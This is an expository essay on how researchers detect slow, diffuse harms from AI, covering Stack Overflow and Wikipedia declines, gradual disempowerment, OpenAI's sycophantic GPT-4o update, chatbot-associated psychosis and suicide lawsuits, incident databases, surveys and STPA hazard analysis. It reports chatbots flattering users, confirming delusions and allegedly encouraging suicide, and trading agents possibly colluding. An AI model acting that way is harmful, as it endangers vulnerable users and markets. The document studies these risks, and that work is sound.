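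AI use may also affect which research gets published. Abdulhai and colleagues studied peer reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026. According to an outside analysis, AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of them. These reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on whether the research was clear and significant. Reviewers chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of reviewer who used it.

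### Questions that nobody posts

For years, programmers posted questions on the website Stack Overflow, where anyone could later read the answers. Someone who asks a chatbot instead may get help faster, but the answer stays in a private conversation. Economists worry that this shift will shrink the knowledge commons, the public knowledge that everyone uses and nobody owns.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect, including its Russian and Chinese counterparts. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to the other sites. If ChatGPT also reduced posting on those sites, the true effect was larger. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs later estimated the fall at 25%.

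Losing some of these questions may do little harm. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) examined questions from 2020 to 2025 and found that the decline was concentrated in easier questions and in topics that Stack Overflow already covered well. Another public answer about how to sort a list would probably add little. But easy questions may also have brought in the beginners who later answered hard ones. Researchers can test for this harm by checking whether good public answers still appear when a new programming language comes out.

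*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) is the best evidence against a general decline in help-seeking. It compared communities where people ask for information with other Reddit communities over six months. The results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%, although an earlier study by Gao and Hahn reported a fall of 8.3% in advice communities. People may go to Reddit for other people's experience, which a chatbot can't offer.

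The Reddit data also show why difference-in-differences often fails for slow effects. In the summer of 2023, many communities restricted posting to protest Reddit's new prices for access to its data. Posting in the information communities jumped by about 40% relative to the comparison group. It fell back, then rose by a similar amount in early 2024, after Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit. An AI effect of a few percent a year would be almost impossible to detect among such swings. A six-month comparison is fairly free of these disturbances, but a slow effect would hardly have begun in that time.

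Pew Research Center reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found about 8% fewer human page views on the site in 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The foundation blames chatbots and AI summaries in search engines, but this is only a before-and-after comparison. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) makes a better comparison, between each English article and its German or French version. After Google introduced its AI summaries, search traffic to the English articles fell substantially relative to the German and French versions.

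A correct AI summary does its reader no immediate harm. However, the Wikimedia Foundation is concerned that fewer visitors to Wikipedia will mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. If so, the harm would show first in the number of active editors and how recently articles were updated. The summaries would get worse later, since they draw on those articles.

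### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers think slow effects like these could end in catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its own future without any AI system seizing power. The argument has five steps:

1. AI gets better and cheaper at work that people do. Firms and governments adopt it because those that don't will fall behind.
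2. The economy, the state and culture need people less. They have served human interests partly because they depended on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
3. People lose leverage. A strike achieves little if machines do the work, and a government that taxes AI companies has less reason to keep workers content.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that grow rich from AI can influence politics, for example, and politicians can then weaken the rules that protect workers.
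5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process, because they would need the influence they have lost.

No step requires a malicious AI or a sudden breakthrough, and a chatbot could pass every test of individual sessions throughout. This loss of influence over society also differs from the disempowerment researchers have measured in chats, where one person gives up their judgment.

The second and third steps are the most open to dispute. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote and governments seek their support. But governments funded by oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens than those funded by taxes, though Norway is an exception. It is unclear whether laws and elections can protect people who have no economic leverage, or for how long.

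*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a version of this scenario as a flowchart in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford basic needs. The last step depends on policy, because a country could tax AI and pay everyone an income. The paper therefore places much of the remedy in how society integrates AI and provides for people's needs, and less in model design. An income could cover basic needs but would not by itself restore people's influence.

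### Accumulative risk

In a related theory, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risks, in which one overwhelming event such as an AI takeover causes the catastrophe, with accumulative risks, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario does not require a final shock.

An invented example shows how damage could build up unnoticed. Suppose a country has five independent ways to keep hospitals running in a crisis, and each works 90% of the time. The chance that all five fail is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If staff forget manual procedures and suppliers cut spare capacity until each works only 60% of the time, the chance rises to 0.4^5, or about one in 100. Total failure is then about a thousand times more likely, although each safeguard is only a third less reliable. If the safeguards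 also rely on the same AI system, they are no longer independent, and the chance that all five fail is even higher.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both theories. It objects that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. This objection is serious because the disruption might slow the technology down. Workers who lose their jobs buy less and vote for restrictions, and a society too fragile to run its hospitals may be unable to build data centers. Defenders can answer that competition between countries would keep development going, but they need to show that this competition would outweigh the resistance.

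### What would count for or against

Both theories have consequences that statisticians could track.

| Indicator | Would support the theories | Would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Wages as a share of national income | A lasting fall as AI use grows | No fall, or a recovery |
| Jobs for experienced workers in exposed occupations | Losses that spread upward from the youngest | Continued growth |
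| Government policy | Weaker response to voters where AI supplies more tax revenue | No such difference |
| Control of automated decisions | Agencies unable to overrule or replace their AI systems | Officials regularly doing both |
| Recovery from cyberattacks and outages | Longer and more widespread disruption | Stable or shorter disruption |

The first three indicators mainly test gradual disempowerment, and the last mainly tests accumulative risk. The second is currently weak evidence against the theories. Experienced workers in exposed occupations have gained jobs, but the theories concern AI that is more capable and more widely used than today's. Falling wages alone would not confirm the theories, because wages can fall for many reasons while people keep their political power. Defenders of either theory should say how far an indicator must move, and by when.

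### How late the evidence arrives

Evidence of slow effects usually arrives years after people adopt a technology, when the AI systems in use are no longer the ones that were studied. The Polish clinics introduced AI in late 2021, but doctors elsewhere could not read about the possible loss of skill until 2025. The Norwegian results followed in June 2026. The first payroll study appeared 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and more than a year later economists still disagree about the cause.

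Data can sometimes be collected quickly. Fairlie and Wu published their analysis of the summer of 2026 that September, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main results every month on a public dashboard, which they describe in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). The delay comes from waiting for an effect to grow large enough to measure and then ruling out other causes, and more frequent updates do not help much with either.

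Some indicators move early. Hiring changes before total employment does, because a firm can stop recruiting long before its workforce shrinks. The number of new questions on a website falls before its old answers go out of date. Zhou describes a study in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when AI was helping them. Researchers could look for this change before detection rates fall. Zhou's hospital already tracks each doctor's detection rate and examination time, and a hospital that uses AI could track these on scheduled days without it.

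Early indicators also give more false alarms. Entry-level hiring falls whenever firms are nervous, and a doctor whose eyes move less may be looking more efficiently. Organizations could make the signals easier to interpret by introducing AI at randomly chosen sites first. A hospital group with 20 clinics could start with ten and compare doctors' unaided detection rates there with those at the other ten for a year or two. It has to do this before all 20 clinics depend on the system.

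## Case reports, incident databases and surveys

A hospital can track how well its doctors work without AI only after somebody suspects that AI might make them worse. Suspicion of a new hazard often starts with one person who notices something odd. In 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney who had not set out to study thalidomide, wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20% of the babies he had seen whose mothers took the drug had severe malformations, compared with about 1.5% of babies generally.

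Relatives are well placed to notice harm from chatbots because they knew the person before the harm began. Someone with a delusion rarely reports it as one. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard has heard from many chatbot users, and especially their relatives, since 2023. Doctors see the people who become ill enough to need treatment, and reporters can connect families who have never heard of one another.

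### From reports to signals

Drug regulators collect such observations systematically. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send in reports of suspected side effects, and analysts search them for signals, or patterns that deserve investigation. One common method, disproportionality analysis, checks whether a problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The same calculation would work for chatbots, as in this invented example.

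| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| All other chatbots | 60 | 2,340 | 2,400 |

Delusions make up 10% of the reports about chatbot A and 2.5% of the reports about the others:

proportional reporting ratio = (40 / 400) / (60 / 2,400) = 4

By a common rule of thumb, a ratio counts as a signal if it is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts depart from what would be expected by chance, and here it is 56.

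The ratio does not measure risk, though, because the table leaves out everyone who had nothing to report. If chatbot A has 80 million users and the others have 40 million between them, chatbot A has 0.5 reports of delusions per million users and the others have 1.5. Chatbot A's users then report delusions a third as often, and the ratio flagged it only because they report other problems less than a third as often. Analysts substitute the total number of reports for the number of users when they don't know the number of users, and it can be a poor substitute.

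Publicity also distorts the ratio. If only 20 people had reported delusions after using chatbot A, the ratio would have been 2.1. A newspaper story that prompted 20 more users to report old experiences would nearly double the ratio without any new cases.

Investigators also need to know how many users would have become ill anyway. If 30 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, about 30,000 of 100 million users will do so in a year even if chatbots have no effect. Many of them will have talked to a chatbot shortly beforehand.

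### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User reports can still reveal a fault very quickly when it is easy to see. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained of flattery, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

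OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before the release. It had tested the update in several ways:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behavior.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Experts on OpenAI's staff talked to the model. Some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.

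OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and the company reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products. The update's metrics were good but a few experts were uneasy about it, and managers decided to release it.

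The cause was probably in training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not work out how much each change contributed.

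By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw a problem with the model. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

More sessions would not have helped much, since the offline evaluations already covered many prompts. Anyone looking for the flattery could have seen it in a single transcript, so the fault was not a structural limit either. The A/B test involved real users, but it measured whether they liked the answers, and in the trials by Ibrahim and colleagues people also tended to prefer a sycophantic chatbot. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

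OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers test models early and to announce even subtle updates. These changes should help with faults an expert can sense in conversation. The company acknowledged that some problems would still appear only in real use.

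OpenAI's account establishes that the model became more sycophantic, but it includes no estimate of how many people were worse off as a result. Some users may have enjoyed four days of excessive praise and forgotten it, while someone who was becoming manic may have acted on it.

### Delusions after long chatbot use

Psychiatrists had worried about that second person for almost two years. According to *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025), Østergaard suggested in August 2023 that generative AI could reinforce delusions in vulnerable people, partly because the conversations seem so real and partly because few people understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoia. He had no cases then, but in 2025 he published an editorial titled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (Østergaard, 2025).

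A case report describes one patient in detail. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a London hospital after a week of sleeplessness, confusion and strange behavior. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. On her phone, her parents found thousands of messages she had exchanged with a chatbot over the previous three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its answers suggested that she had supernatural powers.

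The messages are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote and when, but they do not show that it caused the psychosis. The girl also had a cold, a mild fever and a fast heartbeat. Physical illness can cause confusion and hallucinations, so her doctors investigated that possibility extensively. She might also have asked more questions about her ancestors because she was already becoming ill.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice. As the title indicates, Shah and Morrin did not consider the chatbot the main cause. The chatbot may have made the episode harder to treat, a harm that a search for "AI-induced" illness could miss.

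When doctors suspect that a drug caused a problem, they ask whether the problem began after the patient took it, whether it went away when the patient stopped, whether it returned when they took it again, and what else could explain it. Chatbot cases usually offer evidence on the timing. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviewed 35 reported cases in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use. Improvement after stopping is less informative, because patients who lose access to a chatbot when they enter a hospital often start medication and begin to sleep at the same time. No doctor would deliberately restart the conversations to test whether the symptoms return.

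*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, and that the cases can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish cause. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes one mechanism, in which a person's existing vulnerability combines with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that there is seldom a single tipping point. Some users drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and they may first sleep badly, use the chatbot compulsively or withdraw from other people, even when no message is overtly unsafe. If so, the harm accumulates, and a judge who read only the most alarming session would detect it late.

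### What a search of medical records found

Published cases are a biased selection because doctors write up the unusual ones. A Danish team that included Østergaard took a more systematic approach and searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences.

The researchers searched the notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT suggested. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read each note independently and discussed any disagreements. Delusions were the most common problem, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand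 their symptoms or for company.

The rate of harm is again hard to estimate because the right denominator is unclear. The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone in the records and 30% of those whose notes mentioned a chatbot. As estimates of harm, 0.07% is probably too low because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and 30% is probably too high because a nurse has more reason to write down that a chatbot confirmed a patient's delusion than that it helped with a recipe. Mentions rose over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He thinks there are many more such cases, but agrees that these do not prove causation. He still advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious, which seems reasonable because caution has little downside and the possible harm is severe.

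A case-control study could go further by asking people with a first episode of psychosis, and similar people without one, how much they had used chatbots beforehand. Suppose 60 of 200 patients had been heavy users, compared with 40 of 200 others. The odds of heavy use would be 1.7 times as high among the patients. Dated chat logs would be important for checking whether the heavy use came first, because people often sleep less and become withdrawn in the months before psychosis, and may turn to a chatbot for that reason.

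### Suicides and lawsuits

In the best-known lawsuits, families say that chatbots encouraged suicide, and they often have the messages. The first prominent case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, involved a 14-year-old who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) notes that the court treated the app as a product, so the family could argue that its design was defective. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that free speech law protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused the boy's death.

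In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached him toward suicide and isolated him from his family. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied in court in late November that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that his full chat history showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death.

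Both sides agree that Adam talked to ChatGPT at length in the months before he died, and both rely on the same conversations. ChatGPT could have referred him to help a hundred times and also sent messages that made things worse. The logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether he would have lived without it. The family's law firm says he died on April 11, 2025 (Edelson, 2026), two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so that update cannot have played a part. The parents' complaint concerns the earlier version of GPT-4o.

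More families and users sued OpenAI in November 2025, and Fortune (2025) quotes one of their representatives accusing the company of "emotional manipulation." At the end of January 2026, a judge ordered the California cases to proceed together in San Francisco. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 of them, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. One concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. In April, a federal judge let a separate suit by Soelberg's estate continue, but the ruling was about whether the family could sue in two courts, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

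The coordinated cases were still at an early stage in late 2026. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join them. One is on behalf of the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died after three months of conversations. The complaint alleges that these conversations persuaded him that life was suffering. The group says that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. The other two plaintiffs say that months of use led to psychosis, from which they are recovering.

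These are the plaintiffs' allegations, and their lawyers chose which cases to bring. Researchers could not learn from a verdict how often a product injures people or prevents a death, because a jury in an American civil trial decides whether the product more likely than not contributed to one person's injury. The cases could still produce valuable evidence, because the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and test results that OpenAI has not published.

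### One event, one entry

Researchers can compare such cases with other AI failures in public databases. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects published accounts, mostly news stories, of AI systems that allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit an account. Editors review submissions and group accounts of the same event under one numbered entry. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. Its software scans news from around the world, groups articles about the same event and sorts the events by industry, country and type of harm. The monitor also covers hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

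Incident databases are useful for learning what can go wrong. A hospital that plans to buy a triage system can look up how similar systems have failed. But the number of entries is a poor measure of harm. A fault that affects millions of ChatGPT users may be recorded as one entry, and so may a delivery robot knocking over a pedestrian. A rise in entries may mean more failures, more AI use or more reporters covering AI, and the databases lack the denominators needed to tell these apart.

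Incident databases also miss harms that don't occur as a distinct event. A widower calling his friends less often won't make the news, the growing similarity of job applicants' cover letters has no date, and nobody can name the victim when a law firm's juniors fail to learn to draft contracts. The OECD's definition of an incident includes a series of events, so the obstacle is mainly the method of collection, since software that scans news reports can't find harms the press didn't cover. Rules that require companies to report serious incidents could add some of these cases, but a company would still need to recognize that an incident had occurred.

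A slow harm sometimes enters the record through a substitute event, such as a lawsuit or the publication of a study. The entry then carries the date on which someone described the harm. Health agencies handle this problem by also tracking trends. For flu, they count visits to doctors each week and compare the total with what is normal for the season. A register of AI harms could similarly record an outcome, a population and a baseline for each suspected slow effect.

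### How many people have an AI companion

Surveys can supply the denominators that case reports lack, and they can reach people who never sue, see a psychiatrist or talk to a reporter. In November 2026, Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) puts the sample at more than 16,000, while *Исследование* (Век, 2026) gives it as 15,925. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

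With a random sample that large, chance would move the 33% by less than one percentage point. The wording of the question matters far more. The survey of US teenagers that Zhang and colleagues cite put the figure at about three-quarters, but trying a companion app once is different from treating a chatbot as company. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University counted any social interaction with a language model and arrived at 27% of American adults who use the internet. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users had turned to language models for their mental health. These figures show that the behavior is common, but the differences between them don't measure a trend.

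Averages across countries also hide differences between them. Almost half of Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of Poles who had one. Digital Wellness Lab (2026), the same group at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed teenagers in three countries and found Brazilians the most enthusiastic about AI and the French the most skeptical, with Americans in between.

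### Why lonely people may use AI more

Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The loneliness may have come first, as it may have for the heavy users in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Or something else may have caused both the loneliness and the AI use, as in this invented survey of 1,000 teenagers, 200 of whom have just changed schools.

| | Lonely, among those with an AI companion | Lonely, among those without one |
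|---|---|---|
| Changed schools | 72 of 120 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Did not change schools | 40 of 200 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Everyone | 112 of 320 (35%) | 168 of 680 (25%) |

The companions have no effect on anyone here. Among teenagers who changed schools, those who use a companion are as lonely as those who don't, and the same is true among teenagers who stayed. Yet companion users are lonelier overall, because teenagers who changed schools are both lonelier and more likely to use a companion.

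Researchers who ask about changing schools can correct for this by comparing young people who gave the same answer, but no survey can ask about every factor that might matter. Gallup's researchers warn that they cannot tell which explanation is right. The survey also gives some reason to doubt that AI is replacing friends on a large scale, since 93% of the young people had a close friend whom they saw in person.

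Surveying the same people repeatedly can at least show what came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness predicted later chatbot use and vice versa. The researchers also tracked major life events, which could otherwise explain both loneliness and chatbot use.

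The Star's headline, that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier," goes too far. Slowly failing health, for example, might lead someone to use a chatbot more in March and also make them lonelier in June. The randomized trials, which don't have this problem, found little change in loneliness over a few weeks of assigned use, though people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. An effect may appear over a year that a four-week trial would miss. In early 2027, Gallup's project is due to report more detailed research on young people's experiences. If it surveyed the same 16,000 people again, it could check whether those who had since taken up an AI companion were already lonely in 2026.

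## Hazard analysis before deployment and duties to monitor after it

Case reports and surveys can reveal a harm only after people have used a product. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants search a design for hazards before anyone has data on harm. Researchers have begun to apply the engineers' methods to AI.

Older methods of hazard analysis examine how each component might fail, so they can miss accidents in which every component works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when car ferries in Washington State could not unload because anti-theft devices had disabled the rental cars on board. The rental company had installed the devices to disable any car that moved with its engine off, and they worked as their designers intended when the ferries moved.

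Leveson and Thomas developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a four-step method for finding dangerous interactions as well as broken parts. Suppose a company is designing an AI adviser that 50 million people will consult every day about work, money and relationships.

### Losses and hazards

The analyst first lists losses, meaning damage to anything that users, the company or other people value. Engineers usually list deaths and damaged property, but the method allows any loss that someone finds unacceptable. When Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to image generators that artists use, their list included losses of creativity and diversity. For the adviser, the list might include these:

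- L-1: A user loses close relationships.
- L-2: A user loses the ability to make decisions alone.
- L-3: Public writing and ideas lose variety.

The analyst then lists hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions, and that the designers can influence and would always want to prevent. One example is H-1: the adviser encourages a user to rely on it more while the user's contact with other people is falling. This could lead to L-1 and L-2. "People rely on the adviser" would be too broad. Leveson and Thomas make a similar point about "aircraft in flight", which is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly.

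Each hazard implies a safety constraint. In this case, the adviser must not encourage the user to rely on it more while the user's contact with other people is falling. The rest of the analysis identifies ways the company could break this constraint.

### Control loops

In the second step, the analyst draws the system as a set of control loops. Each loop has a controller (a person, an organization or a piece of software) and a process that it tries to control. The controller acts on the process and receives feedback about the result.

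| Controller | Controlled process | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Conversation with the user | Advice, encouragement, referrals | The user's messages |
| Product team | Adviser | Training, updates, memory settings | Ratings, minutes of use, complaints |
| Regulator | Company | Rules, information requests, fines | The company's reports |

The table already shows that nobody receives feedback on whether users still see their friends, so nobody can tell whether the company is meeting the constraint.

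Rismani and colleagues add that the roles can change. A warning system for infections in premature babies normally supports a doctor's decision, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow its alarms, the system effectively controls the doctor. The adviser could similarly gain control over a user who stops questioning it.

### Unsafe control actions

The third step is to identify when each control action would create a hazard. STPA lists four ways this can happen, and the table applies them to the product team and H-1.

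| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone fails to act | The team keeps a warmer personality in place while users' contact with others falls |
| Someone takes a harmful action | The team rewards the adviser for high ratings when flattery earns the highest ones |
| Someone acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The team turns on long-term memory for everyone before it has studied the effects |
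| Someone stops too soon or continues too long | The team follows users for two weeks when the effect takes six months |

Leveson and Thomas say these four categories are provably complete. Analysts can still miss examples within a category, and they can't find actions that would cause a loss they never listed.

### Causal scenarios

Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might occur. An article by Google engineers, which USENIX, a computing association, published, sorts the explanations into four kinds. For the team that keeps the warmer personality, they might be these:

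- The controller decides badly. The team knows about the decline, but its bonuses depend on minutes of use.
- The feedback is wrong or missing. Ratings rise, and the team assumes that users are doing well.
- The action never takes effect. The team withdraws the update, but other companies keep offering the old version in their own apps.
- The process responds unexpectedly. The update is gone, but users write instructions that restore the personality.

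Each scenario suggests a requirement. The second, for instance, suggests that the company ask a sample of willing users every month how often they see friends. OpenAI had a similar gap in its feedback when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The adviser example benefits from hindsight, though. An analyst in 2021, before the trials of chatbots, might not have thought of H-1.

### Other ways to imagine harm

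STPA starts from one organization's system, but multi-agent hazards may involve several organizations that know little about one another. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) therefore wrote scenarios about whole sectors. They used a system of diagrams they call Agentology to describe how AI agents would interact in an electricity grid and in social welfare, and looked for patterns that no single agent would produce.

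In the electricity scenario, trading agents might all buy or sell at once, keep prices high without an agreement, or develop ways of communicating with one another. In the welfare scenario, agents' shared norms might grow into an unofficial system for scoring citizens. Later experiments, including some with recent models, have made the pricing scenario more credible. But the scenarios were based partly on existing research, so these results are not an independent test of the method used to develop them.

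Another approach is to ask the people a system might affect. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) starts with biases that can enter an AI system, such as unrepresentative data or use in a setting it was not designed for. It turns each bias into a vignette, a short story about a particular person. Human participants and a language model then mark which harms could plausibly follow, and *ECHO* arranges the answers in a grid by type of bias and the person's role.

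When Tantalaki and colleagues applied ECHO to medical diagnosis and hiring, the harms that people expected from a bias depended on the setting and on whose position they considered. A company could use such results to learn which harms patients fear that its engineers overlooked. But ECHO measures what people find plausible, and they may not foresee a harm that feels pleasant at first. It also starts from bias, which is a narrower starting point than STPA's, so it could miss an adviser that isolates its users without being biased against anyone.

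### Evidence that the hazards are real

The best evidence comes from software engineering. In 2021 Google had a program that reduced a service's computing quota if the service seemed to be using less than its share. The program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and it set the new quota below what the service needed. Google delayed such cuts for several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody was warned about this one, and it caused a major outage. STPA directs attention to feedback problems like these. Google's engineers do not say whether they analyzed this program before or after it failed, but they report that STPA has since uncovered hundreds of scenarios in other Google systems before they caused outages. Each analysis took weeks of an engineer's time.

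Leveson and Thomas go further, writing that in every comparison STPA found everything older methods found, and more. In some cases, analysts studied a system without knowing that it had had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. This is a good test because the analysts could not work backward from the answer. However, the handbook gives no figures for these tests, and Leveson and Thomas have an interest in the result.

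An independent experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, supports part of the claim. In it, 21 students analyzed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They identified more safety requirements with STPA than with two older methods, but STPA took them longer, although the handbook describes it as much cheaper than other methods. The experiment did not test whether any of the requirements would prevent an accident.

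The evidence is weaker still for AI. Rismani and colleagues showed that analysts can carry out STPA on three different AI systems, and they checked the hazards against published research and experts' opinions. Nobody has yet listed a chatbot's hazards in this way and then counted how many occurred over the next several years.

These methods also produce long lists of scenarios without probabilities. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) notes that STPA does not focus on how likely a risk is. Suppose an analysis of the adviser yields 300 scenarios, ten of which will happen, and the company can investigate only 30. If it chooses at random, it will find one of the ten on average. It can instead start with the scenarios that have the worst losses, as Leveson and Thomas suggest, but those may also be the least likely.

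Defenders of STPA reply that invented probabilities would be worse than none. A battery manufacturer calculated that its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. This is a good reason to keep studying a hazard even if someone has guessed that it is rare. A company still needs data from users to decide which hazard to study first.

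### Field tests and staged release

In a field test, ordinary people use a system for their own purposes while researchers observe the results. Schwartz and colleagues propose using red teaming to find out what can go wrong and field testing to measure how often it does in regular use. Before testing starts, evaluators and people with a stake in the system would agree on what they want to improve and estimate what might happen without the evaluation.

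In 2024, the US standards agency NIST announced a program of this kind, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which combines model testing, red teaming and field testing. ARIA began with a pilot, and it is unclear whether a larger program will follow. Participation was voluntary, so developers did not have to go through ARIA before releasing a model.

A company can also run a field test by releasing a product in stages. Suppose the maker of the adviser gives long-term memory to a random 1% of its 50 million users, and 2% of those 500,000 people agree to answer a loneliness survey. With these 10,000 answers and another 10,000 from users without memory, the company has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. The test could therefore detect the one-point shift that would make nearly 300,000 more people severely lonely. The company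 would have to keep the groups apart for months, whereas software companies often complete a staged release in days.

Random 1% releases are poorly suited to hazards that depend on how many people use a product. If 1% of sellers have a new pricing agent, an agent with three rivals has only a 3% chance of competing against another copy of itself, so the company would learn almost nothing about collusion. Releasing the agent to every seller in a few randomly chosen towns would be a better test. A 1% release of an assistant that writes cover letters has the same problem, because employers can't notice that applicants sound alike when only one in a hundred uses it.

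### Legal duties after release

Companies have commercial reasons to look for outages but little reason to check whether users are lonely, so whether they do depends largely on what the law requires. The table covers the main duties in the EU and California.

| Duty | Who must comply | Covers harm without an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: assess and reduce systemic risks | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, if the harm counts as a systemic risk |
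| EU AI Act: report serious incidents | The same developers | No |
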